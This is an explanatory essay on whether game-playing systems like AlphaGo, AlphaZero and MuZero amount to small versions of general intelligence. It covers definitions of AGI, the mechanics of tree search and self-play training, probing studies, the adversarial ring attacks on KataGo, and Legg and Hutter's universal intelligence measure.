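# Are Game-Playing AI Systems Such as AlphaGo Small Versions of General Intelligence?

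## The question and the terms it uses

AlphaGo is a computer program that plays Go, an East Asian board game in which two players place black and white stones on a grid and compete for territory. DeepMind, a London company owned by Google, built it. Between 9 and 15 March 2016, AlphaGo played five games in Seoul against Lee Sedol, one of the strongest professionals in the world, and won all but the fourth. A Go player has about 250 possible moves per turn, compared with about 35 in chess, according to ITPro's *‘A definitive preview of the AI era’*. Go programs had played at strong amateur level for years. According to Plaat's textbook on game-playing programs, *Learning to Play* (2020), specialists had thought that grandmaster play was at least a decade off.

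AlphaGo could not play noughts and crosses. It takes in a Go position and outputs a Go move, and a user cannot give it the rules of another game. Silver and Hassabis (2016), in *AlphaGo*, a blog post by two of the program's makers, date the first computer mastery of noughts and crosses to a doctoral student's project in 1952. O'Reilly's *What is Artificial Intelligence?* points out that AlphaGo cannot play chess either, "even on a basic level". People had joked about the same limitation in Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. The Deccan Herald wrote that it would struggle at noughts and crosses against a three-year-old. Engineers could rebuild AlphaGo for a simpler game, but they would be doing the adapting, not the program.

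Is a system like this general intelligence on a small scale, or does it do an entirely different kind of work? People ask this more readily about AlphaGo than they did about Deep Blue, for two reasons.

One reason is that AlphaGo learned. In *DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis on how AI will shape the future*, an interview from the morning after the first game, DeepMind's co-founder and chief executive told Byford that Deep Blue's programmers had distilled grandmasters' knowledge into rules by hand. AlphaGo had gained its skill through practice and study, which he thought "much more human-like". The other reason is that DeepMind's founders wanted to build general intelligence from the start, which raises the question of how far AlphaGo had brought them toward it. They began with old Atari video games because those were manageable, though Fast Company Middle East quotes Hassabis recalling that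 it took months to win a single point at Pong. He told Byford that games interested the company only as a testbed for its algorithms.

### How these systems learn

A *neural network* is a mathematical structure made of many simple connected units, loosely inspired by the brain. Each connection has a strength, which is a number. The network turns an input (such as a board position) into an output (such as a score or a choice of move) by passing values along the connections. *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2016) describes learning as "a process of gradual adjustment of connection strengths". AlphaGo contains neural networks, and so do today's general-purpose AI systems, as the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) notes in its glossary. This similarity doesn't settle much by itself, because many other systems, including spam filters, also contain neural networks.

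To adjust the strengths, the training procedure needs a way to distinguish better outputs from worse ones. It can use positions from experts' games, adjusting the strengths so that the network becomes more likely to output the expert's move. *Reinforcement learning* uses a reward instead. The system acts and receives a score, and training makes the actions that led to high scores more likely. Go is difficult for this method. Hassabis explained to Byford that a player makes a hundred or so moves and then learns only whether they won or lost, not which moves were responsible. Most Atari games give points during play, so the system has more to learn from.

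In *self-play*, the system produces the experience by playing against copies of itself, so it never runs short of opponents, and they improve as it does. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the loop for AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 successor to AlphaGo. The program plays a game against itself, then labels each position with the game's outcome, recorded as +1 or −1, and the move preferences that its look-ahead produced there. Training adjusts the network so that its outputs come closer to those records, and the adjusted network plays the next round. The original AlphaGo learned from the games of human experts before it turned to self-play, whereas AlphaGo Zero started from random moves. *Does AlphaGo actually play Go?* (2019) reports that AlphaGo Zero later beat AlphaGo by 100 games to 0.

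*Pretraining* means training a model to predict large amounts of text or other data before any training on particular tasks. A *large language model* is a large neural network pretrained on text. Given a passage, it assigns a probability to each word or word fragment that might come next. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are built on such models. Developers then train them further, in part by reinforcement learning, where the reward may come from people's ratings of the answers. AlphaGo's first training stage looks a little like pretraining because it came first and used human records, but those records covered only Go, while a language model's training text covers nearly everything people write about, including Go.

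### Narrow, general, universal

A *narrow system* is an AI system that performs well in one domain, or a few closely similar ones, and cannot act outside them. AlphaGo is the usual example. AlphaZero, a later DeepMind program, learned chess and shogi (a Japanese relative of chess) as well as Go. *Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence* (2022) still classes it as narrow because its skill came from playing over five million games against itself, not from generalising. On that paper's account, a general program that had learned chess would apply its expertise to shogi without new training, whereas AlphaZero trained for each game separately.

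Language models have made the word "narrow" harder to use, because a single model can translate, summarise, answer questions and write code. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) still calls such models mostly narrow, because a person has to fit them to each new context by writing the prompt or training them further. It argues that calling this "prompting" instead of "training" doesn't change that. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) says that most experts count ChatGPT as narrow, though it allows that some disagree. It does matter who does the adapting, as the example of rebuilding AlphaGo for noughts and crosses shows. But using "narrow" for both a program that plays one board game and a program that drafts contracts and debugs software hides the difference that a debate about generality needs to discuss. Language models are not narrow in their range of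 tasks, whatever else they may lack.

*Artificial general intelligence*, or AGI, is AI that can learn and perform roughly the full range of cognitive tasks that humans can. It must do both, so a system that had a thousand skills but could not learn another would not qualify.

Nobody owns this definition, and *Pathways to AGI* (2026) reports that there is no agreed one. It puts part of the blame on the companies that build the models, since each tends to offer a definition that fits the features of its own product. Forecasters have several more. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists, among others:

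- "high-level machine intelligence", which can do most human professions at least as well as a typical human;
- a test-based definition that splits human cognition into ten domains, such as reasoning, memory and perception, and adapts psychologists' tests to measure AI on each;
- a definition by one consequential ability, the automation of nearly all AI research.

A system could meet one of these thresholds and miss another, so people who seem to disagree about the facts may be using different thresholds. *Pathways to AGI* reports that Daniela Amodei, president of the AI company Anthropic, has speculated that some commercial models have already reached a kind of AGI. In January 2026, Hassabis said at Davos that current systems were "nowhere near" AGI (Fortune, 2026).

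Generality also comes in degrees. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes a 2023 scheme by Morris and colleagues that has only two grades of breadth, narrow and general, and a reply by Kasirzadeh and Gabriel that proposes five. Their second level is mastery of a set of closely related tasks, such as board games, that share a structure and type of objective. Their fifth covers the whole suite of human cognitive tasks. AlphaZero fits the second level well, but AlphaGo doesn't quite reach it because it plays only one game. Such a scale can show that one system is broader than another, but not whether systems near the bottom work in the same way as one at the top would.

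The word "general" is also ambiguous. It can mean "not specific", as in a general practitioner, who treats most complaints and refers the rest to specialists. It can also mean "universal", as in a general formula for the area of a triangle, which holds for every triangle. In the debate about AlphaGo and AGI, it means "not specific".

The two senses are easy to confuse. *AI Narrative Breakdown. A Critical Assessment of Power and Promise* (2026) presents AGI as "universal AI systems" and adds creativity, consciousness and emotions to the requirements, which makes it much more demanding than the definition above. In December 2025 the ambiguity led to a public quarrel. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then leaving Meta, said on a podcast that general intelligence does not exist, because human intelligence is highly specialised. He argued that humans only seem general to themselves and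 are, for instance, terrible at chess. Hassabis answered that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, as The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports. He granted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree. (The mathematical background is the "no free lunch" theorem, under which no learning method beats all others across every possible problem.) But he thought it remarkable that brains evolved for hunting and gathering could invent chess at all, along with science and the 747.

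Hassabis seems right about the choice of word. LeCun's examples show that people are not good at everything, but hardly anyone who talks about AGI needs them to be. Hassabis did blur his own distinction a little by adding that a general architecture could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. That is again a universal claim, though only about what a system might learn in principle. The question about AlphaGo is how a Go program relates to people's actual ability to take up new games, trades and sciences within a lifetime.

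### Three positions, and why a forecaster needs to choose

The answers that people give fall roughly into three.

- **Small versions.** Game-playing systems are AGI in miniature: AlphaGo does for one game what a general system would do for the world, and what separates them is scale.
- **Some of the parts.** Game-playing systems contain components that AGI will need, such as learning from experience and looking ahead, but AGI also needs others that no amount of Go would supply.
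- **A different kind of work.** Skill in a bounded game with fixed rules is not a lesser amount of general intelligence but something else, and more of it would not add up to AGI.

Few writers hold any of these views in so simple a form. *Does AlphaGo actually play Go?* leans towards the small-versions view when it calls the achievements of AlphaGo's successors "remarkable steps" towards AGI, though it adds that AlphaZero is still a long way from AGI. Hassabis (2026) states the parts view clearly in *From games to biology and beyond*, an essay for the tenth anniversary of the match. He expects AGI to come from combining the world models of Gemini (Google's general-purpose AI model), the search and planning techniques of AlphaGo, and the use of specialised AI tools. A world model is whatever a system uses to predict what will follow from an action. Mitchell (2022) comes close to the different-kind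 view in the slides of a lecture on mistakes in thinking about AI, which list as a fallacy the belief that "narrow AI is on a continuum with general AI". This denies the small-versions view but does not quite assert that the work differs in kind, and it is also compatible with the parts view.

For a forecaster, the choice determines whether a win at Go counts as progress towards AGI. Commentators disagreed about this in the week of the match. The World Economic Forum's *Have we hit a major artificial intelligence milestone?* (2016) called game playing "an important way to measure AI advances", while Scientific American's *Why a Machine Defeating a Human Does Not Signal the Apocalypse* called the victory "a relatively narrow achievement". A year later, after a stronger version had beaten the top-ranked player, Ke Jie, 3–0, Tsang (2017) judged in *From AlphaGo to Artificial General Intelligence*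 that AlphaGo had made only a small step towards AGI. Someone who thinks game-playing work differs in kind from work on AGI would not grant even a small step.

Suppose that in 2015 a forecaster expected a program to beat the best Go players in 2026, and AGI to arrive in 2060. The Go result then comes in March 2016, ten years early. If AlphaGo is a small version of AGI, progress toward AGI is faster than she believed, and she should move her AGI date earlier, perhaps by a lot. If AlphaGo does a different kind of work, she was wrong about Go but has little reason to change her AGI date. On the parts view, the change depends on which part of AGI she expected to take longest. She should move the date earlier if that part was learning and search, but AGI may be about as far away as before if it was something AlphaGo never had to do.

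## How AlphaGo and its successors choose a move, and what they learn about the game

In principle a program could play perfect Go by following every possible line of play to the end of the game. *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016), the paper that introduced AlphaGo, gives the number of lines as roughly b^d, where b is the number of legal moves per turn (about 250 in Go) and d is the number of turns (about 150). That number has about 360 digits, so no computer can follow every line. A Go program has to save work by considering only some of the moves at each turn, and by stopping well before the end of the game to judge the position it has reached.

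Difficulty in judging positions held Go programs back. Chess beginners learn that a rook is worth five pawns and a bishop three, and a chess program can start from the same values. Deep Blue's evaluation combined more than 8,000 such factors, according to Nielsen's *Is AlphaGo Really Such a Big Deal?*. Strong Go players talk about a position having "good shape", but nobody had managed to turn that into a formula. From 2006, programs instead evaluated a position by playing out many partly random games from it and counting how often each side won, but this only brought them to amateur strength.

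AlphaGo uses two neural networks to reduce how much it has to search. Its *policy network* estimates how likely each possible move is to be worth considering. Its *value network* estimates how likely the player is to win from a given position. AlphaGo combines the two networks in a *tree search*, which looks ahead by trying out sequences of moves and comparing the positions they lead to.

### One move, step by step

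The tree starts at the current position, and each branch is a move. For every move in the tree, AlphaGo stores three numbers:

- P, the probability that the policy network gave the move;
- N, the number of times the search has tried it;
- Q, the average value of the positions that the search reached through it.

The search consists of thousands of passes through the tree, called *simulations*. Each has four steps.

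1. From the current position, AlphaGo follows the move with the highest score (the rule is below), then the highest-scoring reply, and so on until it reaches the edge of the tree.
2. If the search has come to this position often enough, AlphaGo adds it to the tree, and the policy network supplies a P for each legal move there.
3. AlphaGo evaluates the position twice. The value network gives an estimate. A much cruder policy also plays the game out to the end, which is called a *rollout*, and the result counts as +1 or −1. AlphaGo takes the average of the two.
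4. It adds this result to the running average Q of every move on the path and raises each N by one.

The crude policy matched human experts' moves only 24% of the time, compared with 57% for the policy network. But it took 2 microseconds per move instead of 3 milliseconds, so it was fast enough to finish whole games.

The rule for choosing which move to follow is to take the highest value of

Q + c × P × √(ΣN) / (1 + N)

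where ΣN is the number of visits to all the moves in that position together, and c is a constant that the designers set. Q rewards moves that have turned out well so far. The rest is a bonus for moves that the policy network liked and the search has not yet tried much. It shrinks as N grows, so a move that looked promising at first has to keep its place by its results.

Suppose c = 1 and the search has tried three moves, A, B and C, a total of 64 times. The square root of 64 is 8.

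| Move | P | N | Q | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 50 | 0.52 | 0.6 × 8/51 ≈ 0.09 | 0.61 |
| B | 0.3 | 10 | 0.55 | 0.3 × 8/11 ≈ 0.22 | 0.77 |
| C | 0.1 | 4 | 0.40 | 0.1 × 8/5 = 0.16 | 0.56 |

The next simulation follows B. The policy network gave B half the probability it gave A, but B has done slightly better in its few simulations. If the averages stayed the same, B would get about 25 simulations in a row before A's score caught up. The constant c controls how much the search explores moves other than the current leaders. The 2016 program used c = 5. With that value, B would still come first, but C would overtake A (1.20 against 0.99) because the search has hardly tried it.

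When time runs out, AlphaGo plays the move with the most visits. In the example this would be A, although B has the higher average. B's average comes from only ten simulations, so it can be high by luck. A could collect fifty visits only by scoring well repeatedly. The version that played matches extended the search if the most-visited move did not also have the highest average. With more time, B would either lose its higher average or overtake A in visits.

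Silver and colleagues also tested versions of AlphaGo with parts removed by having them play each other. They measured strength in Elo points, where a 230-point lead means winning about 79% of games. Without search, the policy network rated 1,517, well below the 1,929 of Crazy Stone, the best earlier program. Adding search raised the rating to 2,177 with the value network but no rollouts, 2,416 with rollouts but no value network, and 2,890 with both, as in the full program. Looking ahead therefore accounted for a large part of AlphaGo's strength.

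A result from the same paper helps explain P's role, which is to give the search a good shortlist of moves. The team had two policy networks. One imitated human experts, and the other started as a copy of it and then improved through self-play. The self-play network won more than 80% of their direct games, but AlphaGo as a whole played better when its search used the imitator. The team guessed that this was because people's choices spread over several promising moves, while reinforcement learning had concentrated on the single best one.

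### Move 37

In the second game against Lee Sedol, AlphaGo played move 37 on the fifth line from the edge, where professionals rarely play so early. *Does AlphaGo actually play Go?* describes the move as a breach of ancient Go wisdom that confused Lee and soon proved crucial to AlphaGo's win. The choice needs explaining because AlphaGo had learned its shortlist of moves from human games, and a human expert would hardly consider this one.

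The selection rule allows for it. P affects only the bonus, so a low P delays a move without excluding it. For example, if a move has P = 0.001 and the search has never tried it, then with c = 5 and its average counted as zero, its score is 0.005 × √(ΣN), which reaches 0.6 after 14,400 simulations. If the leading move's score is then below 0.6, the search tries the untried move. If the positions that follow are evaluated well, Q rises, and the search keeps returning to the move because of its results. The value network, which supplies half of each evaluation, was trained on self-play games rather than human ones, so its evaluations were not tied to human preferences.

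The Washington Post asked several experts whether the move was creative, according to *Leveling the Playing Field* (Canaan, Salge and colleagues, 2019), a paper on contests between humans and game programs. Pedro Domingos thought it was, while Jerry Kaplan credited clever programming. Both can be right, since clever programming produced a move that was new and good, but such a move is weak evidence of generality. The paper also describes TD-Gammon, a small neural network that Gerald Tesauro built at IBM in the early 1990s and that learned backgammon from self-play. Nobody would call it a general intelligence, yet it chose an opening play that experts of the time did not prefer, later analysis proved the choice right, and players changed their habits.

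### How AlphaGo Zero trains

The team trained the original AlphaGo in stages. The imitating policy network came first and learned from 29.4 million positions in 160,000 games that strong amateurs and professionals had played on an internet server. The self-play network came next, and then the value network. When the team trained the value network on complete human games, it memorised who had won each game instead of learning to judge positions, because successive positions differ by one stone and share the same result. Its squared error was 0.19 on the games used for training and 0.37 on new ones. To fix this, the team generated 30 million self-play games and took a single position from each, which brought the errors to 0.226 and 0.234.

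AlphaGo Zero replaced all these stages with one loop. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes a single network that outputs a list of move probabilities, p, and a value, v, for the position.

1. The program plays a game against itself. Before each move it runs 1,600 simulations, about 0.4 seconds' worth, with the network supplying both P and the evaluation. There are no rollouts.
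2. It turns the visit counts into probabilities, π. For the example above, 50, 10 and 4 visits become 0.78, 0.16 and 0.06. During the first 30 moves it picks moves at random according to π, so that the games vary, and after that it plays the most-visited move.
3. When the game ends, the program labels every position with the winner: z is +1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 otherwise.
4. Training adjusts the network so that p comes closer to π, and v closer to z.
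5. The new network plays 400 games against the best one so far. If it wins more than 55% of them, it takes over the generation of games.

Step 4 works by making a quantity called the *loss* as small as possible:

loss = (z − v)² − Σ π log p + k‖θ‖²

The first term is the squared error of the value. If the network gave a position 0.5 and the player won, the term is 0.25. If the player lost, it is 2.25. The second term is smallest when p equals π. In the example, the network gave the three moves 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the search gave them 0.78, 0.16 and 0.06, so the second term is about 0.73. It would fall to about 0.66 if the network's numbers matched the search's, but it can't reach zero because π is spread over three moves. In the third term, θ stands for all the connection strengths and k is a small constant. This term discourages large strengths, which makes memorising harder.

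The loop works because search usually finds better moves than the network would choose on its own. The network learns to give, without search, the answer that previously took it 1,600 simulations, and the next search starts from that better first guess. The final AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days on 29 million games, rated 5,185. The same network without any search rated 3,055, nearly as high as the AlphaGo that had beaten the European champion Fan Hui in 2015, which rated 3,144 with its search running on 176 graphics processors. Training therefore turns some of the program's "calculation" into "intuition", though search still added more than 2,000 points to the final program's rating.

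Training on human games turned out to be unnecessary. In a shorter run, three days and 4.9 million games against itself produced a version that beat the AlphaGo that had played Lee Sedol 100–0. For comparison, the team trained an identical network on human experts' moves. That network predicted professionals' moves better than the self-taught one did, but the self-taught network beat it within 24 hours of starting training.

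### What each successor no longer needed

AlphaGo Zero also dropped the hand-made inputs. The original networks received each position as 48 layers of information. Some layers gave the number of *liberties* (adjacent empty points) a chain of stones had, or showed whether a move would win a *ladder*, a running capture that can cross the whole board. AlphaGo Zero received only the current and past locations of the stones. Its design still relied on facts about Go, however. A Go position means the same after a rotation or reflection, so the team turned each position into eight equivalent ones.

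Chess has no such symmetry, since pawns move only forward and castling differs on the two sides. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) introduced AlphaZero, which plays chess and shogi as well as Go. It omits the rotations, allows for draws, and uses the same settings for all three games, except that the random noise that encourages the search to try unusual moves is scaled to the typical number of legal moves in each game. In 100 games against Stockfish, then a champion chess program, AlphaZero won 28 and drew 72. Against Elmo, the leading shogi program, it won 90 and lost 8. It examined about 80,000 chess positions per second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million.

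AlphaZero's training method was general, but Silver and colleagues started each game's network from random connection strengths, so the shogi network gained nothing from what the chess network had learned. To make AlphaZero play a fourth game, a person has to write down the game's rules, devise a way to encode its positions and moves, and start the training over.

AlphaZero's search still had the rules. Whenever it tried a move in its head, so to speak, a piece of ordinary code told it exactly what the board would look like afterwards. The rules were its world model, and the model was perfect. MuZero had to learn one. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, built it from three connected functions:

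- a representation function turns what the program observes, such as the board or the Atari screen, into a list of numbers called a hidden state;
- a dynamics function takes a hidden state and a possible action, and outputs the next hidden state and the immediate reward;
- a prediction function takes a hidden state and outputs move probabilities and a value, as AlphaZero's network does.

The search then runs entirely on hidden states. In training, MuZero takes part of a game it has played, feeds in five actions in order, and compares its predictions at each step with what happened. The loss is the sum of the errors in reward, value and move probabilities. It doesn't require the hidden state to look like a board, or even to contain enough information to reconstruct one, so MuZero can discard anything that doesn't help it predict wins and good moves.

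In Go, MuZero slightly exceeded AlphaZero, with a smaller network. Its learned model still worked well when the team gave it up to 10 seconds per move, although it had trained with searches of about 0.1 seconds and the longer searches could have compounded small errors in the model. In Atari, MuZero beat the previous best program in 42 of 57 games, but extra search helped only slightly and stopped helping at around 100 simulations. The team suspects that the model was less accurate in Atari. A later section discusses the dispute over whether learning a model like this amounts to reasoning about a world.

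MuZero learned "without the rules" only in the sense that they were not built into its search. During training it played real games, and an ordinary implementation of each game, with the rules programmed in, accepted its moves, updated the board and reported the winner. The table lists what people still had to provide for each program.

| Program | What it no longer needed | What designers still supplied |
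|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | A hand-written formula for judging positions | The rules, human games, 48 layers of Go-specific inputs, simple patterns for the rollouts, tree search |
| AlphaGo Zero | Human games, Go-specific inputs, rollouts | The rules and a scoring method, the 19 × 19 grid, the board's symmetries, tree search, search settings tuned on Go |
| AlphaZero | Symmetries and tuning for each game | The rules of each game, an encoding of its positions and moves, tree search, a fresh round of training per game |
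| MuZero | The rules during look-ahead | A working copy of the game to practise on, the possible actions, the reward, tree search |

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected to the claim that these programs learn from a blank slate. Canaan and colleagues summarise his argument: AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero combine learning with knowledge their designers built in, they could not have learned the rules or the idea of tree search, and they cannot handle a variation of the game without more training. MuZero later weakened the point about rules, but the points about tree search (see the last column of the table) and variations still hold. The original AlphaGo illustrates the problem with variations. In Go, White gets a few extra points to make up for moving second. A human professional could adjust to a change in this compensation after a sentence of explanation, but AlphaGo's value network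 was trained with it fixed at 7.5 points. For handicap games against other programs, where the stronger side would normally give up the compensation, the team therefore used non-standard rules that kept it at 7.5.

### What the trained networks know

The networks may learn more than how to pick moves. After three hours of self-play training, AlphaGo Zero grabbed stones greedily, like a beginner. After 19 hours, its games showed the basics of *life and death* (whether a group of stones can be captured) and of territory. By 70 hours, it was playing balanced games with several fights at once. It also found many of the standard corner sequences that professionals use, and later came to prefer some that were previously unknown. AlphaZero found each of the 12 most common human chess openings.

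AlphaGo Zero learned parts of the game in a different order from humans. Beginners learn ladders early because the idea is simple enough: the chased stones run in a zigzag, and the player looks along the diagonal for a friendly stone. AlphaGo Zero mastered ladders late in its training. One plausible reason is that a person can grasp the rule and apply it to a ladder of any length, while the network has to learn the pattern from many cases, and a ladder can stretch across the whole board.

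Researchers can study what AlphaZero learned by examining its network as well as its play. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath and colleagues (2022) took concepts that chess players and chess programs use, such as material balance and king safety, and computed their values for a large set of positions. They then tested whether a simple formula, called a *linear probe*, could calculate the same values from the activity of the network's units. It could for many concepts, which became readable as training progressed, although nobody had taught AlphaZero any chess theory. Probes can show that the information is present, but not that the network uses it to choose moves. Still, it would be odd for a network to develop a readable measure of king safety that had nothing to do with its play.

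In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap through Concept Discovery and Transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts that people do not have. They searched the network's internal activity for patterns that separated AlphaZero's preferred lines from inferior ones, and kept those that did not appear in human games and that a second network could learn from examples. They then showed four grandmasters positions illustrating these patterns, along with AlphaZero's moves. All four did better afterwards on new positions of the same kind. The sample is very small, and top grandmasters may improve at any unusual type of puzzle with practice. But the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that the network holds only a huge collection of unrelated cases, because seeing a few such cases would not help people much with new ones.

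### The attacks on KataGo

A Go program far above human strength can lose to a weak player, which one would not expect if its networks held real concepts of the game. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang et al., 2022) demonstrated this with KataGo, a freely available program that learns by self-play in much the same way as AlphaGo Zero. Wang and colleagues trained an attacking program solely to beat a fixed version of KataGo, and let it consult KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The attacker won more than 97% of the games at settings where KataGo plays better than any human, even though human amateurs could beat the attacker.

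An early form of the attack led KataGo to pass too soon and lose under the literal scoring rules that computers use. Go players objected that this was a technicality, since any human referee would have awarded KataGo the game. The main attack doesn't depend on the scoring rules. The attacker gets KataGo to form a ring of stones around a small enemy group, then slowly surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo rates the ring as safe until it is too late to save it, and loses a large number of stones. The pattern is simple enough that a strong amateur on the research team learned it and beat top programs with no help from a computer. The attack also worked against other Go programs that the attacker had never trained on.

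*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng et al., 2024) tested three ways to defend KataGo against the attack. The first added positions from the attack to KataGo's training. The second alternated over many rounds between training a new attacker and training KataGo to resist it. The third used a different type of network. Some of these defenses stopped the original attack, but a newly trained attacker still won most of its games against each one. Most of the new attacks that worked reliably were again variations on the ring.

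The programs' weakness against ring-shaped chains is more likely to come from their training than from the type of network they use. Programs in the AlphaGo family use *convolutional* networks, which process an image by combining neighbouring points, layer by layer. The AlphaZero paper pointed out that this suits Go, whose rules concern adjacent points. Local processing might go wrong on a ring, because judging whether the chain is in danger requires counting its liberties all the way round without losing track of where the count started. But the attackers also beat the replacement, a *transformer*, which can relate distant points directly and is the type of network behind today's language models. Good players rarely build such rings against each other, so self-play produced few of them in training, and the networks learned a way of judging groups that works in the positions that self-play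 does produce.

Nielsen had warned of something like this in the month of the Lee Sedol match. He wrote that people use "intuition" for many different abilities, and that capturing one doesn't mean capturing the others. He pointed to image-recognition networks that label a picture correctly and then mislabel it after a change too small for a person to see. The ring is a similar failure, though one might have expected a program with search to catch the mistake by looking ahead.

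The contest between KataGo and its attacker was unequal in a way no human match is, because the attacker could practise for as long as necessary against a fixed opponent that could not learn from defeat. A human champion with no memory of earlier games might also have exploitable habits, but it is hard to believe that these would include failing to notice that an enormous chain of stones was being surrounded. Any club player who knows that a chain with no liberties is captured can apply this to a ring of stones on first seeing one. KataGo is better than that player at almost everything in Go, but it had not learned this simple rule in as general a form.

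### Does AlphaGo play Go?

In the title of a 2019 paper, the philosopher Holger Lyre asked whether AlphaGo can be said to play Go at all. The doubt begins with Ned Block's thought experiment about a machine that holds a sensible conversation by looking up each reply in an enormous table. Most people would deny that such a machine was intelligent, however well it talked. Lyre thinks this objection works against Deep Blue, which in his view manipulated symbols by rules its programmers had supplied. The objection is much weaker against AlphaGo, which learned how to choose its moves.

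Another question is whether Go stones mean anything to the program. Lyre distinguishes different kinds of meaning. The word "tree" has meaning because it refers to trees, and a learner can't work out what it refers to from grammar alone. A chess knight refers to nothing and is a knight because of what the rules let it do, which Lyre calls meaning by *functional role*. Go stones have this second kind of meaning, so on this view a program that has learned the role of each stone and pattern has everything that matters for meaning in the game, and AlphaGo does play Go.

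On another view, AlphaGo does not play Go, because it has no part in the human practice of the game. This view rests on an idea Lyre takes from Ludwig Wittgenstein, that rules exist only within a shared public practice. Wittgenstein imagined a god who creates, for two minutes, an exact copy of a part of England, including someone doing what a mathematician does in the middle of a calculation. On Lyre's reading, this person is not calculating, because there is no practice of mathematics around him.

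The argument from practice seems the weaker of the two as applied to AlphaGo. The program played a refereed public match under agreed rules and received the highest professional rank, 9-dan. Human professionals now study its games, as Plaat notes. If taking part in a practice is what counts, AlphaGo's makers arranged for it to do a good deal of that. If the program must also know that it is taking part, AlphaGo plainly fails the test, but this has no bearing on what a forecaster wants to know, which is how well it plays and what it could learn next.

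Functional role is the more useful test, because people can check it. Lyre wrote that one would have to look inside the network to see whether it represents stable concepts, and the probes of AlphaZero do some of that. The KataGo attacks, which came after his paper, complicate his answer. A living group has the same role in Go whatever its shape. KataGo's internal stand-in for "this group is safe" matches that role in nearly every position that arises between good players, but not when the group forms a ring. One could say that KataGo has the concept imperfectly or that it has a different concept that mostly coincides with ours, and the choice is partly one of wording. Either way, a program can be far better than any human in ordinary games and still lack an idea that follows simply from the rules.

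## What "a scaled-down version of general intelligence" could mean

On the small-versions view, only scale separates AlphaGo from AGI. But "scale" might refer to the size of the domain, the amount of computation, a score on some measure of intelligence or the distance still to go, so two people who accept the view may believe different things. There are at least four claims to keep apart:

- *Same algorithm.* AlphaGo's algorithm would yield AGI if it had a larger domain and more computation.
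- *Shared parts.* AlphaGo contains some of the parts that AGI cannot do without.
- *Low score.* There is a scale on which AGI scores high and AlphaGo scores low.
- *Stepping stone.* Improving AlphaGo leads step by step to AGI.

Each of these can be true while another is false, as cars show. A model car with a working petrol engine is a scaled-down car in the plainest sense, since the same design built larger would more or less be a car. But improving the model is not a stepping stone to a car, because hobbyists who improve model cars for racing make them lighter and lower, and no amount of this produces something that can carry a family. An engine on a workbench is a part that every petrol car needs, though it scores nothing on a scale of speed. A horse has a lower score than a car on that scale, but shares no parts with one. The horse-drawn carriage was a stepping stone, because early car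 makers put engines into carriages and then replaced the rest piece by piece, although a larger carriage with more horses would never have become a car.

Likewise, one claim about AlphaGo can be true while another is false. Even if AlphaGo Zero's training loop would produce AGI in a rich enough world, running it on Go for 40 days instead of three only makes it better at Go. And if designers eventually reached AGI through a series of programs that began with AlphaGo, replacing its components until none of the originals were left, AlphaGo would have been a stepping stone even though its algorithm was the wrong one.

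A formal measure of intelligence could settle only one of the four claims, the low-score claim. Researchers have proposed several such measures, which differ greatly in how they apply to a program like AlphaGo.

### Universal intelligence

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, wanted a definition that would apply to any machine, whatever its senses or its internal workings. (Shane Legg later co-founded DeepMind.) They went through a large number of informal definitions and found a common core, which is that intelligence is an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Their formula turns this into a number, written with the Greek capital upsilon:

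Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

- π is the *agent*, meaning anything that receives observations and rewards and chooses actions. AlphaGo counts, and so does a person.
- μ is an *environment*, which includes the rule for handing out rewards and therefore the goal. Go against a particular opponent, with 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, is one environment.
- Σ means that the formula adds up a term for every environment that a computer program could describe.
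- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in the environment. Legg and Hutter admit only environments in which this total cannot exceed 1.
- K(μ) is the environment's *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short program can print it. A trillion coin flips almost certainly have no description much shorter than the list itself.

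The factor 2^(−K(μ)) is a weight that halves with every additional bit. Some such weighting is unavoidable because infinitely many environments cannot all count equally. Legg and Hutter based theirs on Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. For example, nearly everyone continues the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. The polynomial 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 fits the same four numbers and gives 58, but that answer would be marked wrong on an intelligence test. Under the weighting, an agent that favors simple explanations collects more reward on average.

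An invented case with four environments shows how this affects specialists. The specialist is perfect in the most complex environment and useless in the other three, while the generalist is mediocre in all four.

| Environment | K (bits) | Weight | Specialist's V | Generalist's V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1/8 = 0.125 | 0 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 5 | 1/32 ≈ 0.031 | 0 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 5 | 1/32 ≈ 0.031 | 0 | 0.3 |
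| 4 | 8 | 1/256 ≈ 0.004 | 1 | 0.3 |
| **Υ** | | | **0.004** | **0.057** |

The generalist scores about fifteen times as much as the specialist. The specialist cannot raise its score within its own domain, because its V there is already 1.

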